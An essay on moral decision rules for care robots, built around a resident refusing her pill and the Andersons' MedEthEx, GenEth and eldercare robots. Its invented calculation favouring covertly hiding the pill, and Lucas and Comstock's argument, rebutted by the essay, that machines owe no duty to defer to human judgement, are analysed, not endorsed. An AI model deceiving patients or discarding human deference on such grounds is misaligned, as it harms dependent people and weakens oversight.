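# Deontological and consequentialist decision rules for care robots

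## What a care robot has to decide, and two kinds of rule for deciding it

A care robot is a machine that assists, monitors or keeps company with a person who depends on others for part of daily life. Some do physical work, such as My Spoon, which helps people who have trouble eating, and the Sanyo Bath Robot, which washes people. Others, such as the robotic seal Paro, mainly offer company, and a few do both. As these machines act with less supervision, they face choices that nurses and relatives make every day, often without noticing that the choices are moral ones. Rules for such choices can come from deontological theories, which start from duties and prohibitions, or from consequentialist theories, which start from results.

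Suppose a robot in a care home brings a resident, Edith, her daily blood pressure pill, and she says she won't take it. The robot can accept that and leave, remind her in half an hour, or try to persuade her by explaining what the pill is for. It can also notify the nurse on duty. Handing a decision to a responsible human in this way is called *escalation*. Finally, the robot could deceive Edith by crushing the pill into her jam or, if it is strong enough, use force.

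A deontological rule requires or forbids a kind of action for what it is, even when breaking the rule would bring a better result. For example, a robot with the rule "Never deceive a resident" rejects the jam without considering Edith's blood pressure. A consequentialist rule ranks actions only by how good their expected outcomes are. A robot with that kind of rule keeps the jam as an option and has to estimate what each option would lead to and how good or bad that would be.

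Suppose reminders and persuasion have failed. In this invented example, skipping the pill carries a 5% chance of serious harm, scored at −100, and taking it cuts the chance to 1%. Accepting Edith's refusal then has an expected value of 0.05 × (−100) = −5. Hiding the pill in her jam changes this to 0.01 × (−100) = −1, but adds a 10% chance that she finds out and stops trusting her food, scored at −30. That adds −3, for a total of −4, which is slightly better than −5, so a consequentialist robot should hide the pill. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the total drops to −7, and the robot should accept her refusal. A robot with a rule against deception would not hide the pill in either case. It would not hide the pill even if missing it were nearly certain to kill her, which is the usual objection to rules of this kind.

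### Duties

Deontologists hold that conforming to a moral norm makes a choice right, whatever the consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar versions forbid a wrongful act even when it would prevent several acts of the same kind. A robot bound by such a rule would not be allowed to tell Edith one lie to stop a careless night nurse from telling her three. Critics find this paradoxical because, if lies are bad, three must be worse than one. The common reply is that each agent has a personal duty not to lie, but no duty to keep the total number of lies down.

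Most such duties are prohibitions, which only rule out options. Prohibiting deception and force leaves four of Edith's six options. These four are the *permissible set*, and the two prohibitions give the robot no way to choose among them.

The best-known source of these prohibitions is Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who demanded that people always treat one another as ends and never merely as means. The word "merely" matters because people can use each other without doing wrong. Edith uses the nurse to get her medicine and the nurse uses Edith to earn a salary, which is acceptable as long as both go along with it. Hiding the pill gives Edith no chance to decide for herself, and on Kant's view a kind motive does not make that right. He made no exception even for benevolent lies.

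Kant is less help when two duties collide. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who lived from 1877 to 1971, dealt with collisions by way of the *prima facie duty*, a duty that binds unless a weightier one overrides it in the case at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) ranks this as the most innovative element of his theory. Sacramento State's *Ethical Intuitionism (Ross)* groups his seven duties by where they come from:

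- duties to others that need no earlier act: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not causing harm) and justice
- duties that grow out of one's own earlier acts: fidelity (keeping promises and telling the truth), reparation and gratitude
- a duty to oneself, self-improvement

Ross never meant the list to be final. He later treated justice and self-improvement as parts of beneficence, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023).

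For Edith, beneficence favours getting the pill into her, non-maleficence counts against frightening or hurting her, and fidelity counts against hiding it in jam. Which duty weighs most depends on the situation, such as whether she is refusing a vitamin or insulin. Ross gave no fixed ranking or formula and relied on judgement in each case. According to the Sacramento State summary, an agent facing several conflicting duties should seek the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over wrongness, but this doesn't specify how much each duty weighs. A thoughtful nurse can decide without weights, but a programmer needs an explicit principle. One early project on refused medicine had a machine learn such a principle from example cases.

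Ross's duties don't fit neatly into either kind of rule. One of them, beneficence, concerns results, so a robot built on his list takes outcomes into account. But Ross denied that only outcomes matter. Under classic utilitarianism, an agent should break a promise if doing so would produce even slightly more happiness than keeping it, and Ross thought that was plainly wrong.

### Outcomes

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. Its classic form is utilitarianism. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, pointed out that the pleasure-based version rests on two separate claims: that whatever produces the most good is right, and that only pleasure is good in itself. The builder of an outcome-based robot has to consider both claims. Before the robot can maximise anything, somebody has to decide whether Edith's good consists of her blood pressure,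 her comfort, getting her own way, or some mixture. If getting her own way counts for a lot, the robot will often respect a refusal, but only because of the weight somebody assigned to it, and a large enough medical benefit can always outweigh it.

Under act consequentialism, an act is right if and only if no available alternative would bring more net good. Under rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose general acceptance would have better consequences than the acceptance of any incompatible rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the difference with a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Act consequentialism seems to require the operation because more people would live. Rule consequentialism forbids it because doctors misjudge consequences and because patients who knew of a rule allowing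 this would avoid hospitals.

The same reasoning applies to hiding pills in jam. Hiding one pill might do some good, but a known policy of hiding pills would make every resident distrust the food at breakfast. Act consequentialists object that other people's mistakes cannot make an agent's act wrong when the agent knows it is not making one. This objection is fair for a single surgeon but has less force for software, because the same program may run in every room of the home, and whoever writes it cannot avoid setting a policy.

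Another variant is *satisficing*, which means choosing an option that is good enough by a set standard, without searching for the best one. This is appealing for a machine with limited time. Philosophers object that it allows an agent to withhold an easy benefit for no reason, and that nobody has found a non-arbitrary way to set the standard.

All of this concerns what makes an act right (a *criterion*), which is different from how an agent should choose what to do (a *procedure*). Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, the three classic utilitarians, all denied that people must calculate before every act. The encyclopedia compares this to golf, where physics governs the flight of the ball but golfers do not compute forces before they swing. Utilitarians add that people who try to calculate often get it wrong, which is a reason, by the criterion itself, not to calculate. Hooker,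 in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a procedure dominated by rules. He adds that those who then deny rules any place in the criterion face a difficulty, because they may have to tell an agent to follow a rule and afterwards judge that following it was wrong.

Nobody can tell from a robot's code which moral theory it follows. "Never hide medicine in food" could come from a Kantian, or from a utilitarian who doesn't trust the robot to calculate consequences. The two would disagree only about exceptions, because the utilitarian would drop the rule given good evidence that hiding pills works out better. Sidgwick imagined an elite, better than others at calculating, who might secretly use the utilitarian calculation directly. Speed alone would not qualify a computer for this role, because it would also need to know how Edith will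 feel about pills hidden in her jam.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many deontologists think it matters whether a robot does something to Edith, by hiding the pill, or lets something happen to her, by rolling away. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on deontological ethics contrasts holding a baby's head under water with seeing a baby face down in a puddle and doing nothing. On the view it describes, the strictest duties forbid drowning the baby, but they require rescuing it only if the bystander has a special relationship to it, as a parent does. An act consequentialist considers the death equally bad either way, and some critics of deontology argue that the distinction has no moral weight.

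A care robot's position is closer to a parent's than a passer-by's, because the home has put it in Edith's room to look after her, although the duty itself probably belongs to the home and the people who run the robot. The case is less clear when the robot withdraws help. Some deontologists count removing a protection as merely *allowing* harm, provided this returns the person to a morally appropriate baseline. But suppose the robot has reminded Edith to take her pills every evening for a year, and she has stopped keeping her own pillbox. If the reminders stop, she is worse off than if the robot had never arrived, so saying that it only stopped helping is a poor defence.

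### People who depend on care

Edith's situation is difficult for both theories. She may lack *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision at this particular time. The law has tests for capacity, which matter most when a user asks for something harmful. Kantian respect is respect for someone who can reason about her own life, so it is unclear what it requires of a robot when Edith refuses because she believes the nurse is poisoning her. A consequentialist who measures good by satisfied preferences has a similar problem, because people can want to drink a glass of acid that they think is beer, or want to die only because they are depressed. Counting only informed preferences helps, but then the robot has to guess what Edith would want if she were well.

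She also cannot easily leave or complain. Vandemeulebroucke, Dierckx de Casterlé and Gastmans (2018), in *The use of care robots in aged care*, a systematic review of the ethical literature, describe Amanda and Noel Sharkey's worry that older people may forget a robot is monitoring them and behave in ways they never would if they remembered. Her silence is neither consent nor good feedback for an outcome-based robot, so a mistaken estimate of what she likes can go uncorrected for months.

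She also needs things done for her. By waiting, a robot can harm someone who cannot reach a glass of water, although leaving a healthy adult alone is usually safe. Illness is only part of what makes her vulnerable. *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia* (2024) takes up the philosopher Judith Butler's view that everyone is vulnerable but social conditions make some people more so. For example, a resident depends less on the robot if her corridor has enough staff to help her.

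Medical ethicists discuss such cases using the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Respect for autonomy means letting people make informed decisions about their own care and act on them. Non-maleficence and beneficence are the duties not to cause harm and to do good, much as in Ross, and justice means sharing benefits and burdens fairly. For care robots, *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (2026) extends non-maleficence to cover emotional manipulation and algorithmic errors, and takes beneficence to require measurable benefit. The principles leave room for judgement about which one an issue falls under. *What helps, what hinders?* (2024), a focus-group study of a robot in group therapy for people with dementia, places refusal of the robot under autonomy but deception by it under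 non-maleficence.

The four principles aren't ranked, so they help describe Edith's case but don't settle it. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, whose work the 2018 review covers, distinguish autonomy from independence, which they define as the ability to act on one's choices without needing other people's consent, co-operation or resources. Making Edith take medicine that keeps her on her feet would protect her independence but override her autonomy. Sorell and Draper ask whether a robot may coerce someone into a regime that will make them more independent later.

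### Which theories writers on care robots use

Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues started from 914 database hits and ended with 28 publications, dated 2002 to 2016, that made a fully worked-out moral argument about robots in aged care. They found four approaches in these publications.

| Approach | Publications | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 6 | Older people as ends in themselves, with rights to freedom, privacy and dignity |
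| Principlist | 5 | The four principles of biomedical ethics |
| Objective-list | 8 | Goods or capabilities that make a life go well, such as bodily health, play and affiliation |
| Care-ethical | 5 | The relationship between a particular carer and a particular person |
| None of the four | 7 | Mostly deception, and how robots change people's idea of being human |

Three publications fall under two approaches, which is why the rows add up to 31. (The review's text gives seven objective-list papers, but its own table has eight.)

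No consequentialist approach appears, which is odd given how much of the debate is about predicted benefits and harms. Part of the explanation is that approaches with other labels also consider outcomes. An objective list is a theory of what is good, and some consequentialists already maximise a mixture of happiness and capabilities. The deontological writers consider effects too. The Sharkeys concluded that deception as such is less worrying than treating a robot as human when that leads to bad consequences. Michael Decker, also in the deontological group, held that protecting older people's health sometimes requires restricting their freedom, for example when they refuse medication. A writer's category is therefore a weak guide to what that writer would have the robot do about Edith's pill.

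People close to dementia care seem to give more weight to results. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (2023) cites two interview studies in which a few relatives and staff feared that robotic pets infantilise people, while others thought the improvement in mood mattered more.

The 2018 review left out publications that dealt only with robot design, where engineers' attempts to program ethical rules would usually appear. Its 28 papers are mostly about whether and how people should use care robots, and they mention only in passing what a robot should do after someone like Edith says no.

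Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, provide a much broader review. They cover 248 publications, but only on social robots in the care of older people, and only up to a search in early 2023. They use the four principles plus explicability to identify ethical issues, rather than sorting by theory. Explicability is roughly the demand that people can understand a system and know who answers for it. They count whatever promotes a principle as an opportunity and whatever violates one as a hazard, and they list conflicts and ambiguous cases as unsettled questions. They arrive at 60 top-level categories and deliberately give no verdicts.

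Edith's evening raises questions on the unsettled list, which includes whether a robot may ever act without consent to protect someone, who should decide when a person is cognitively impaired, and whether deception about relationships is acceptable for its benefits. Several of these appear in the 2018 review as positions that one camp or another defends, so the larger survey is, if anything, further from an answer. Karaosman (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, likewise found limited attention to ethical and legal aspects in the design of robots for the home. Leineweber and colleagues add that many claims about the effects of social robots, including effects on quality of life, still lack sufficient empirical support. This is a particular problem for a consequentialist robot, which has to quantify those effects.

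## A patient refuses medicine, and the robot weighs its duties

From the mid-2000s, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, tried to find a formula for weighing duties, which Ross had not provided. They collected ethicists' verdicts on particular cases and had a program search for a principle that reproduces all of them. A patient who refuses medicine was one of their main examples for more than a decade.

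The Andersons began by judging actions only by their outcomes. With the computer scientist Chris Armen, they wrote Jeremy, a program named after Bentham that recommended the action with the highest expected total of pleasure minus displeasure for everyone affected. They moved on because, as they explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), this method was easy to program but can justify killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject.

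### MedEthEx, an adviser for health workers

Their next program, MedEthEx, deals only with cases where a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The question is whether the health worker should accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Forcing the treatment is not an option. The program uses three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles (non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy) and treats each as a prima facie duty.

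Each action gets three scores. For non-maleficence, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe harm that the health worker could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence uses the same scale for the action's effect on the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A fully autonomous decision is based on sufficient understanding of the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

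Suppose a patient will probably die of an infection without an antibiotic, but refuses it because of a long-standing religious belief. Trying again to persuade the patient scores (2, 2, −1), and accepting the refusal scores (−2, −2, 2). The team judged that accepting is right. To turn this into a case, the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's, which gives (−4, −4, 3). MedEthEx learned from four such cases.

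| Refused treatment | Reason for refusing | Right action | Difference in non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a probably fatal infection | Long-standing religious belief | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| Medicine that eases some symptoms of a virus | False rumours that it is unsafe | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life | Conviction that he has no cancer | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
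| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth | Resignation, probably from depression | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

Adding up the three duties with fixed positive weights cannot give the right answer in all four cases. Let *a* be the weight of autonomy, and *n* and *b* the weights of the other two duties. The antibiotic case comes out right only if 3*a* is greater than 4*n* + 4*b*, so autonomy has to weigh at least a third more than the other two duties together. The chemotherapy case comes out right only if 2*n* + 2*b* is greater than 2*a*, so the other two together have to weigh more than autonomy.

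Anderson and colleagues used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for rules covering every positive example and no negative one. The scales allow 18 possible cases, and the principle learned from four of them gave the right answer in the other 14. Under this principle, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or to a large loss of benefit. The worker should always accept a fully autonomous refusal, even if the patient dies. The principle generalises less impressively than it sounds, because the clause about fully autonomous refusals settles nine of the 18 cases.

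If Edith understands what her blood pressure pill does and has decided against taking it, MedEthEx would advise the nurse to accept her decision. If she is refusing because of a false rumour about the pill, and skipping it would harm her, MedEthEx would advise the nurse to try again to change her mind.

### EthEl and the Nao robot

MedEthEx left the decision to a human. EthEl, a prototype reminder system, used the same approach to decide for itself when to remind a patient to take a medicine and when to tell an overseer about a refusal. A simpler device might call the doctor after every third refusal, whether the medicine was a vitamin or a heart drug.

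The Andersons then put the principle into Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 cm tall, and described the robot in *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010). The overseer, typically a physician, enters when the medicine is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the greatest good the medicine could do and how long until that good is lost. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and it updates the scores as time passes. It can walk to the patient, hand over the medicine and talk. It emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

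The robot's decision in this design depends largely on timing. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson imagine a more capable EthEl doing its rounds in an assisted-living home. It reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he'll take it later, which the robot accepts because little is at stake. By the second reminder, he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, according to his doctor. When he ignores the robot, it explains the problem, and when he still doesn't answer, it goes to find a nurse.

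ElliQ, a commercial companion robot shaped like a desk lamp, already keeps track of a user's medicines and can notify a caregiver when the user feels unwell (Berlinger et al., 2026).

### How GenEth finds a principle

The team chose MedEthEx's duties in advance, but GenEth, a later tool, infers duties through a dialogue with an ethicist (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). The ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then example cases with the right answer for each. For every case, the ethicist also names the features that matter, such as harm, and how strongly they are present. If harm is present in the worse action, the program infers a duty to minimise harm.

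The program also detects contradictions. Suppose an ethicist gives a refused vitamin and a refused dose of insulin identical scores, but wants the robot to notify a nurse only about the insulin. Two cases with identical scores cannot have opposite answers, so the ethicist has to add a feature that distinguishes them or widen the scale for harm.

An ethicist using GenEth arrived at three duties for medication reminders: minimising harm (scored from −1 to 1), maximising benefit (−2 to 2) and respecting autonomy (−1 to 1). In Anderson and Anderson's example, a patient refuses a medicine and will come to some harm without it. Notifying the overseer scores 1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 on harm and 1 on autonomy. Notifying is the better action here, so the case is represented by its scores minus those for not notifying. With a 0 for benefit, which plays no part, this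 gives (1 − (−1), 0, −1 − 1), or (2, 0, −2). The positive harm difference means that notifying is better at preventing harm.

A principle consists of clauses, and each clause sets the lowest acceptable difference between two actions for each duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet every bound in at least one clause. The search starts with a single clause whose bounds are so low that every answer passes, right or wrong. The program then raises the bounds until no wrong answer passes, and adds a clause whenever this excludes a right answer. Three invented training cases illustrate the process.

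1. A refusal will harm the patient, and ethicists favour notifying. The right answer is (2, 0, −2), and its reverse, (−2, 0, 2), has to fail. Raising the harm bound to −1 blocks the reverse and still lets the right answer through.
2. A refusal costs the patient a little comfort, and ethicists favour leaving him alone. The right answer is now (0, −2, 2), and the reverse, (0, 2, −2), has to fail. Raising the autonomy bound to −1 blocks it but also shuts out the right answer from the first case. The program adds a second clause to let that answer back in, which requires a harm difference of at least 1.
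3. A refusal costs the patient a large benefit, and ethicists favour notifying. The right answer is (0, 4, −2) and the reverse is (0, −4, 2). Raising the first clause's benefit bound to −3 blocks the reverse. The right answer needs a third clause, which requires a benefit difference of at least 3, because a bound of 2 would readmit the wrong answer from the second case.

These are exactly the bounds in the principle that GenEth learned. It ranks notifying above not notifying if

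- the harm difference is at least 1, or
- the benefit difference is at least 3, or
- the harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference is at least −3 and the autonomy difference is at least −1.

### Two refusals

The table shows how the principle applies to two refusals. The first is Anderson and Anderson's example. In the second, the patient refuses a pill that would have done a little good.

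| Clause | Harmful refusal (2, 0, −2) | Small benefit missed (0, 1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at least 1 | Met | Not met |
| Benefit at least 3 | Not met | Not met |
| Harm at least −1, benefit at least −3, autonomy at least −1 | Not met, because autonomy is −2 | Not met, because autonomy is −2 |
| Result | Notify | Do not notify |

The third clause fails in both comparisons, but it matters when the robot compares the actions in the opposite order. When the benefit is small, subtracting the values for notifying from those for leaving the patient alone gives (0, −1, 2). This meets all three bounds, so leaving him alone is the better action. When refusal is harmful, the same subtraction gives (−2, 0, 2), which fails the bound on harm.

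Reversing the order also shows that when the harm difference is exactly 1, the first clause favours notifying while the third can favour not notifying. None of the three training cases above covers this, because their harm differences are all 0 or 2. When a principle favours both actions, the Andersons, in their later work, treat neither as preferable, so the robot may do either.

More surprisingly, autonomy counts for little once harm is involved. The first clause sets no limit on the loss of autonomy, so the robot reports every refusal with a harm difference of 2, however carefully the patient has thought about it. MedEthEx would tell a doctor to accept the religious patient's refusal of the antibiotic, but this robot would report it to the nurse. The two results are compatible because reporting only escalates the case, and the nurse can still accept the patient's decision. But no clause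 protects a patient whose main wish is that the nurse not know.

### The robot with seven duties

The Andersons' most developed system is an eldercare robot, which they built with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute in both simulated and physical form. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) presents it as an instance of the same approach. The robot chooses among six actions: charging its battery, reminding the patient, engaging a patient who has not moved for a while, warning the patient, notifying an overseer, and returning to a position where it looks for tasks. "Warning" means telling the patient that the robot will notify the overseer if the patient keeps refusing.

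The robot first converts its sensor data and what it has been told into ten yes-or-no facts, such as "refused medication" and "low battery". A decision tree, which the project's ethicist trained with examples, uses those facts to score every action on seven duties. The robot then ranks the actions with a ten-clause principle and carries out the top one.

In a worked example from *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, a reminder is due. Reminding is the only action that satisfies the duty to honour commitments, and it comes first. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) covers the next stage, in which the robot has a full battery and has reminded the patient, who has refused the medicine. Three of the robot's six actions matter most here, and they differ on four duties.

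| Action | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Maximise good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for other tasks | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot ranks warning above notifying because warning intrudes less on autonomy and the two are otherwise equal. It also ranks warning above leaving to look for other tasks, because one clause allows a loss of up to 2 on doing good in exchange for a gain of at least 1 on preventing harm, and warning gains 2. The robot therefore warns first and notifies only if Edith does not respond positively. This gives her a chance to change her mind, although she may hear the warning as a threat if she is afraid of the nurse.

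None of the ten facts identifies the medicine the patient refused. Nao's overseer entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, but in the version Liao and colleagues describe, refusing a vitamin and refusing insulin produce the same scores and the same warning. Adding facts would fix this, but each new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible situations that the ethicist's examples have to cover.

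Anderson and Anderson presented explanation as a strength of the approach, because a robot can trace its choice to a clause, and the clause to the cases behind it. Liao and colleagues concede that the existing robot could not explain its actions, since much of the relevant knowledge was implicit, and they add a formal system of arguments so that it can. In the refusal example, each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument in its favour, and the clauses generate attacks on the weaker arguments. Only the argument for warning survives, and the attacks that defeated the others serve as the explanation.

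### What agreement with ethicists can show

The Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test to test GenEth's principles. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. In the Andersons' variant, ethicists and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match theirs. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers, or about 88%, matched the machine's. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, and on each of those most of the ethicists still agreed with the machine.

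One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the machine every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or about 85%. 60% of the questions came from the training cases, which GenEth's principles match by construction. For those questions, the test measures only whether other ethicists agree with the answers the team put in. The other 11 or so questions were new. Each dilemma has two possible actions, so guessing would match about half the time.

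The result is still some evidence that ethicists agree about simple cases, and that a short principle can capture what they agree on. It doesn't show that their shared answers are right. If ethicists as a profession overvalue autonomy, a machine that copies them will overvalue it too and still score well. The ethicists also judged written descriptions, so nobody tested whether a robot facing a real patient would assign the right scores. The Andersons expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would improve agreement. It probably would, but partly because the ethicists would then know which features the machine counts.

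The most disputed area was the MedEthEx question of whether to accept a patient's refusal or try again. The Andersons reply that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that agreement was clearer in the other three. This is only partly reassuring for care robots, because a robot has to make the same decision when a patient refuses medicine.

### Duties, outcomes or both

The Andersons regard their approach as a mixture of deontology and consequentialism. They think any theory with one absolute principle, whether Kant's or the utilitarians', runs into exceptions, and they chose Ross's list of duties because it includes both kinds of obligation. In their systems, the scores for harm and benefit estimate outcomes, while the score for autonomy depends on how the robot treats the patient.

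Learned principles differ in how they combine deontological and consequentialist elements. MedEthEx's clause on fully autonomous refusals works like a deontological rule, because no harm or lost benefit on the scale can override it. The notification principle has no such clause, and a sufficient risk of harm always overrides autonomy. The same method produced both principles, so it is neutral between the two approaches. If a panel of utilitarians supplied the answers, GenEth would search for a principle that fitted them. Utilitarian critics argue that a robot that weighed only welfare would reach the same verdicts on refused medicine.

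The strictest prohibitions are built into the robot's list of possible actions, not its principle. Whoever wrote the list left out crushing a pill into Edith's jam and holding her down, so none of these robots will weigh or do either. The robot picks the best action on the list rather than only ruling out unacceptable ones. Anderson and Anderson consider this important because a robot that only follows prohibitions might never fetch a nurse for someone in distress.

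Hooker and Kim (2018) argue on deontological grounds, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, that a score is the wrong way to represent autonomy. (J. N. Hooker is not the philosopher who wrote about rule consequentialism.) Suppose a company could raise its share price by having an innocent manager jailed for fraud. If 10,000 shareholders would each gain one point, the wrong done to her needs a score of −10,001 to outweigh their benefit, but if there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why her autonomy should be worth more when more people profit from violating it.

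This criticism would be decisive against a system that added up scores, but the learned principles don't work that way. MedEthEx, for example, has a clause that accepts any fully autonomous refusal, however large the benefit of overriding it. The criticism is stronger against the notification principle, which doesn't protect autonomy in this way.

Hooker and Kim propose deriving rules from consistency instead of from ethicists' intuitions. They require that an agent's reasons for an action still make sense if everyone with those reasons acts the same way. Lying for convenience fails this test because nobody would believe the lies. Hiding pills in jam seems to fail too, because it would cause distrust.

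### Whose values the robot should learn

Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at the University of Göttingen, objects to the source of the answers. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019), Misselhorn asks what makes anyone an expert in ethics. Moral philosophers agree with each other far less than experts in most fields do, and people in a liberal democracy have a right to their own idea of a good life. So the fair way to find out what matters in someone's care is to ask that person.

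In *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024), Misselhorn bases the objection on what the philosopher John Rawls called the burdens of judgement, the reasons why careful, rational people still disagree about morality. The evidence is complex, moral concepts are vague, and people weigh the same considerations differently because they have lived different lives. If such disagreement is reasonable, a panel that fixes the weights for everybody in care is paternalistic, even when its members all agree. The Andersons later took part in work that gives some weight to public opinion, but Misselhorn answers that this only adds the majority's view to the experts'.

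She also thinks three duties are too few, because they combine physical health with mental well-being and omit dignity and privacy, and she objects that the system applies each principle it learns rigidly to everyone. Nao treats two patients with the same prescription the same way, even if one dreads another stroke and the other dreads being watched.

Misselhorn's alternative starts from the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen. The approach lists what people must be able to do and be in order to flourish, and holds that they have a moral claim to these capabilities. The list includes life, bodily health, the use of one's senses and mind, and forming one's own conception of the good. The robot uses the list as a fixed framework, and each user decides how much weight each item gets. Building the module takes four steps.

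1. Researchers interview people who need care about which values matter to them. Ethicists discuss the answers with them in focus groups, because some old people have come to believe that they are a burden and deserve little.
2. The researchers write everyday scenarios in which those values conflict. For example, how soon should the robot intervene if the user hasn't moved for a while, and should it report health data to a hospital?
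3. Programmers turn the scenarios into a form the robot can process.
4. During set-up, the user chooses between options in the scenarios, and the robot builds a profile of how that user ranks the values.

The robot then applies the profile to new situations and adjusts it as the user comments on its decisions. If Edith ranked autonomy high and worried little about her health, it would remind her less often and less insistently. The 2024 paper calls such a system a moral avatar, an extension of the user's own moral character, and says the user must be able to override any of its decisions. Misselhorn suggests it might protect autonomy better than relatives or human carers, who may be tempted to impose their own values. She prefers asking users about scenarios to inferring their values from their behaviour, because collecting behavioural data could violate the privacy that some users care about.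 Neither paper reports a trial.

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) adapt the robot to its setting instead of to one person. They argue that ethical requirements vary even within a region. They simulate an eldercare robot whose "character", an idea borrowed from virtue ethics, can be tuned to each place where it works.

The Andersons' best reply is that their method needs much less agreement than Misselhorn supposes. Ethicists have to agree only on particular cases of what a machine may do, not on a theory. The Andersons argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. They say a machine should not decide where ethicists disagree. GenEth can also show whether a dispute is about which features matter, how strongly they are present or how much weight they should have. They hold that expertise comes from thinking long and carefully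 about ethics, which most people have not had occasion to do.

MedEthEx's antibiotic case strengthens this reply because it shows that people can agree on who should decide while disagreeing deeply about what is worth choosing. The ethicists did not need to share the patient's religion, or even think it reasonable, to agree that the decision was his.

This works well for accepting or rejecting a treatment but less well for the many small choices in between. Ethicists can agree that a robot should respect Edith's autonomy without knowing whether three reminders would annoy or comfort her. Banning machines from deciding disputed cases doesn't settle that question either. Hooker and Kim point out that not choosing is also a choice, and a robot that does nothing after a refusal has in effect accepted it.

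The Andersons' and Misselhorn's approaches are technically closer than the dispute suggests. GenEth learns from cases with answers attached, and its search doesn't require those answers to come from an ethicist. The obstacle Misselhorn identifies comes from the Andersons' choice to use ethicists' answers. A patient could supply the answers instead, perhaps within limits that ethicists had set for serious harm.

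But she designed her own proposal for people who live at home, are physically frail and can still make basic decisions about their lives, and she excludes care homes and people with cognitive impairments. Edith lives in a care home and may not have the capacity to decide about her pill. If Edith trained an avatar now, it might include her fear that the nurse is poisoning her among her values. If she had trained one ten years ago, someone would still have to decide whether the robot should follow the answers she gave then or her refusal now.

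## A robot whose only duty is welfare

Misselhorn would let each patient decide how much the different values weigh. A more radical objection to the Andersons is that a care robot should not be weighing several duties in the first place. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a chapter of the volume *Machine Medical Ethics*, argue that a properly programmed robot may eventually have only one. Their argument has three steps:

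1. Humans have a single duty that outranks everything else, which is to satisfice expected welfare.
2. Whatever duties humans have, machines have too.
3. So a machine's single overriding duty is also to satisfice expected welfare.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Lucas and Comstock support the first premise mostly by assuming that consequences determine whether an action is right and that happiness is the only good. They say they have no space to defend consequentialism in full, and instead point to what rival theories require. Divine command theories, for example, require a supernatural lawgiver, and Ross's theory requires moral truths as self-evident as the axioms of geometry.

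To defend the second premise, they ask what extra duties a machine could have. They find only one plausible candidate, always deferring to a human's judgement, and reject it because human judgement is prone to prejudice and bias. But a robot can defer on some decisions without deferring on all of them, as it does in escalation, and nurses' occasional bias is no reason to trust an untested program more.

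They call the theory satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism. It counts everyone's happiness equally, judges each action separately and requires only an option that is good enough. They define a decision as good enough if it produces "overall gains in happiness for some without costing anyone unhappiness". The effort of gathering information and doing the calculation counts too.

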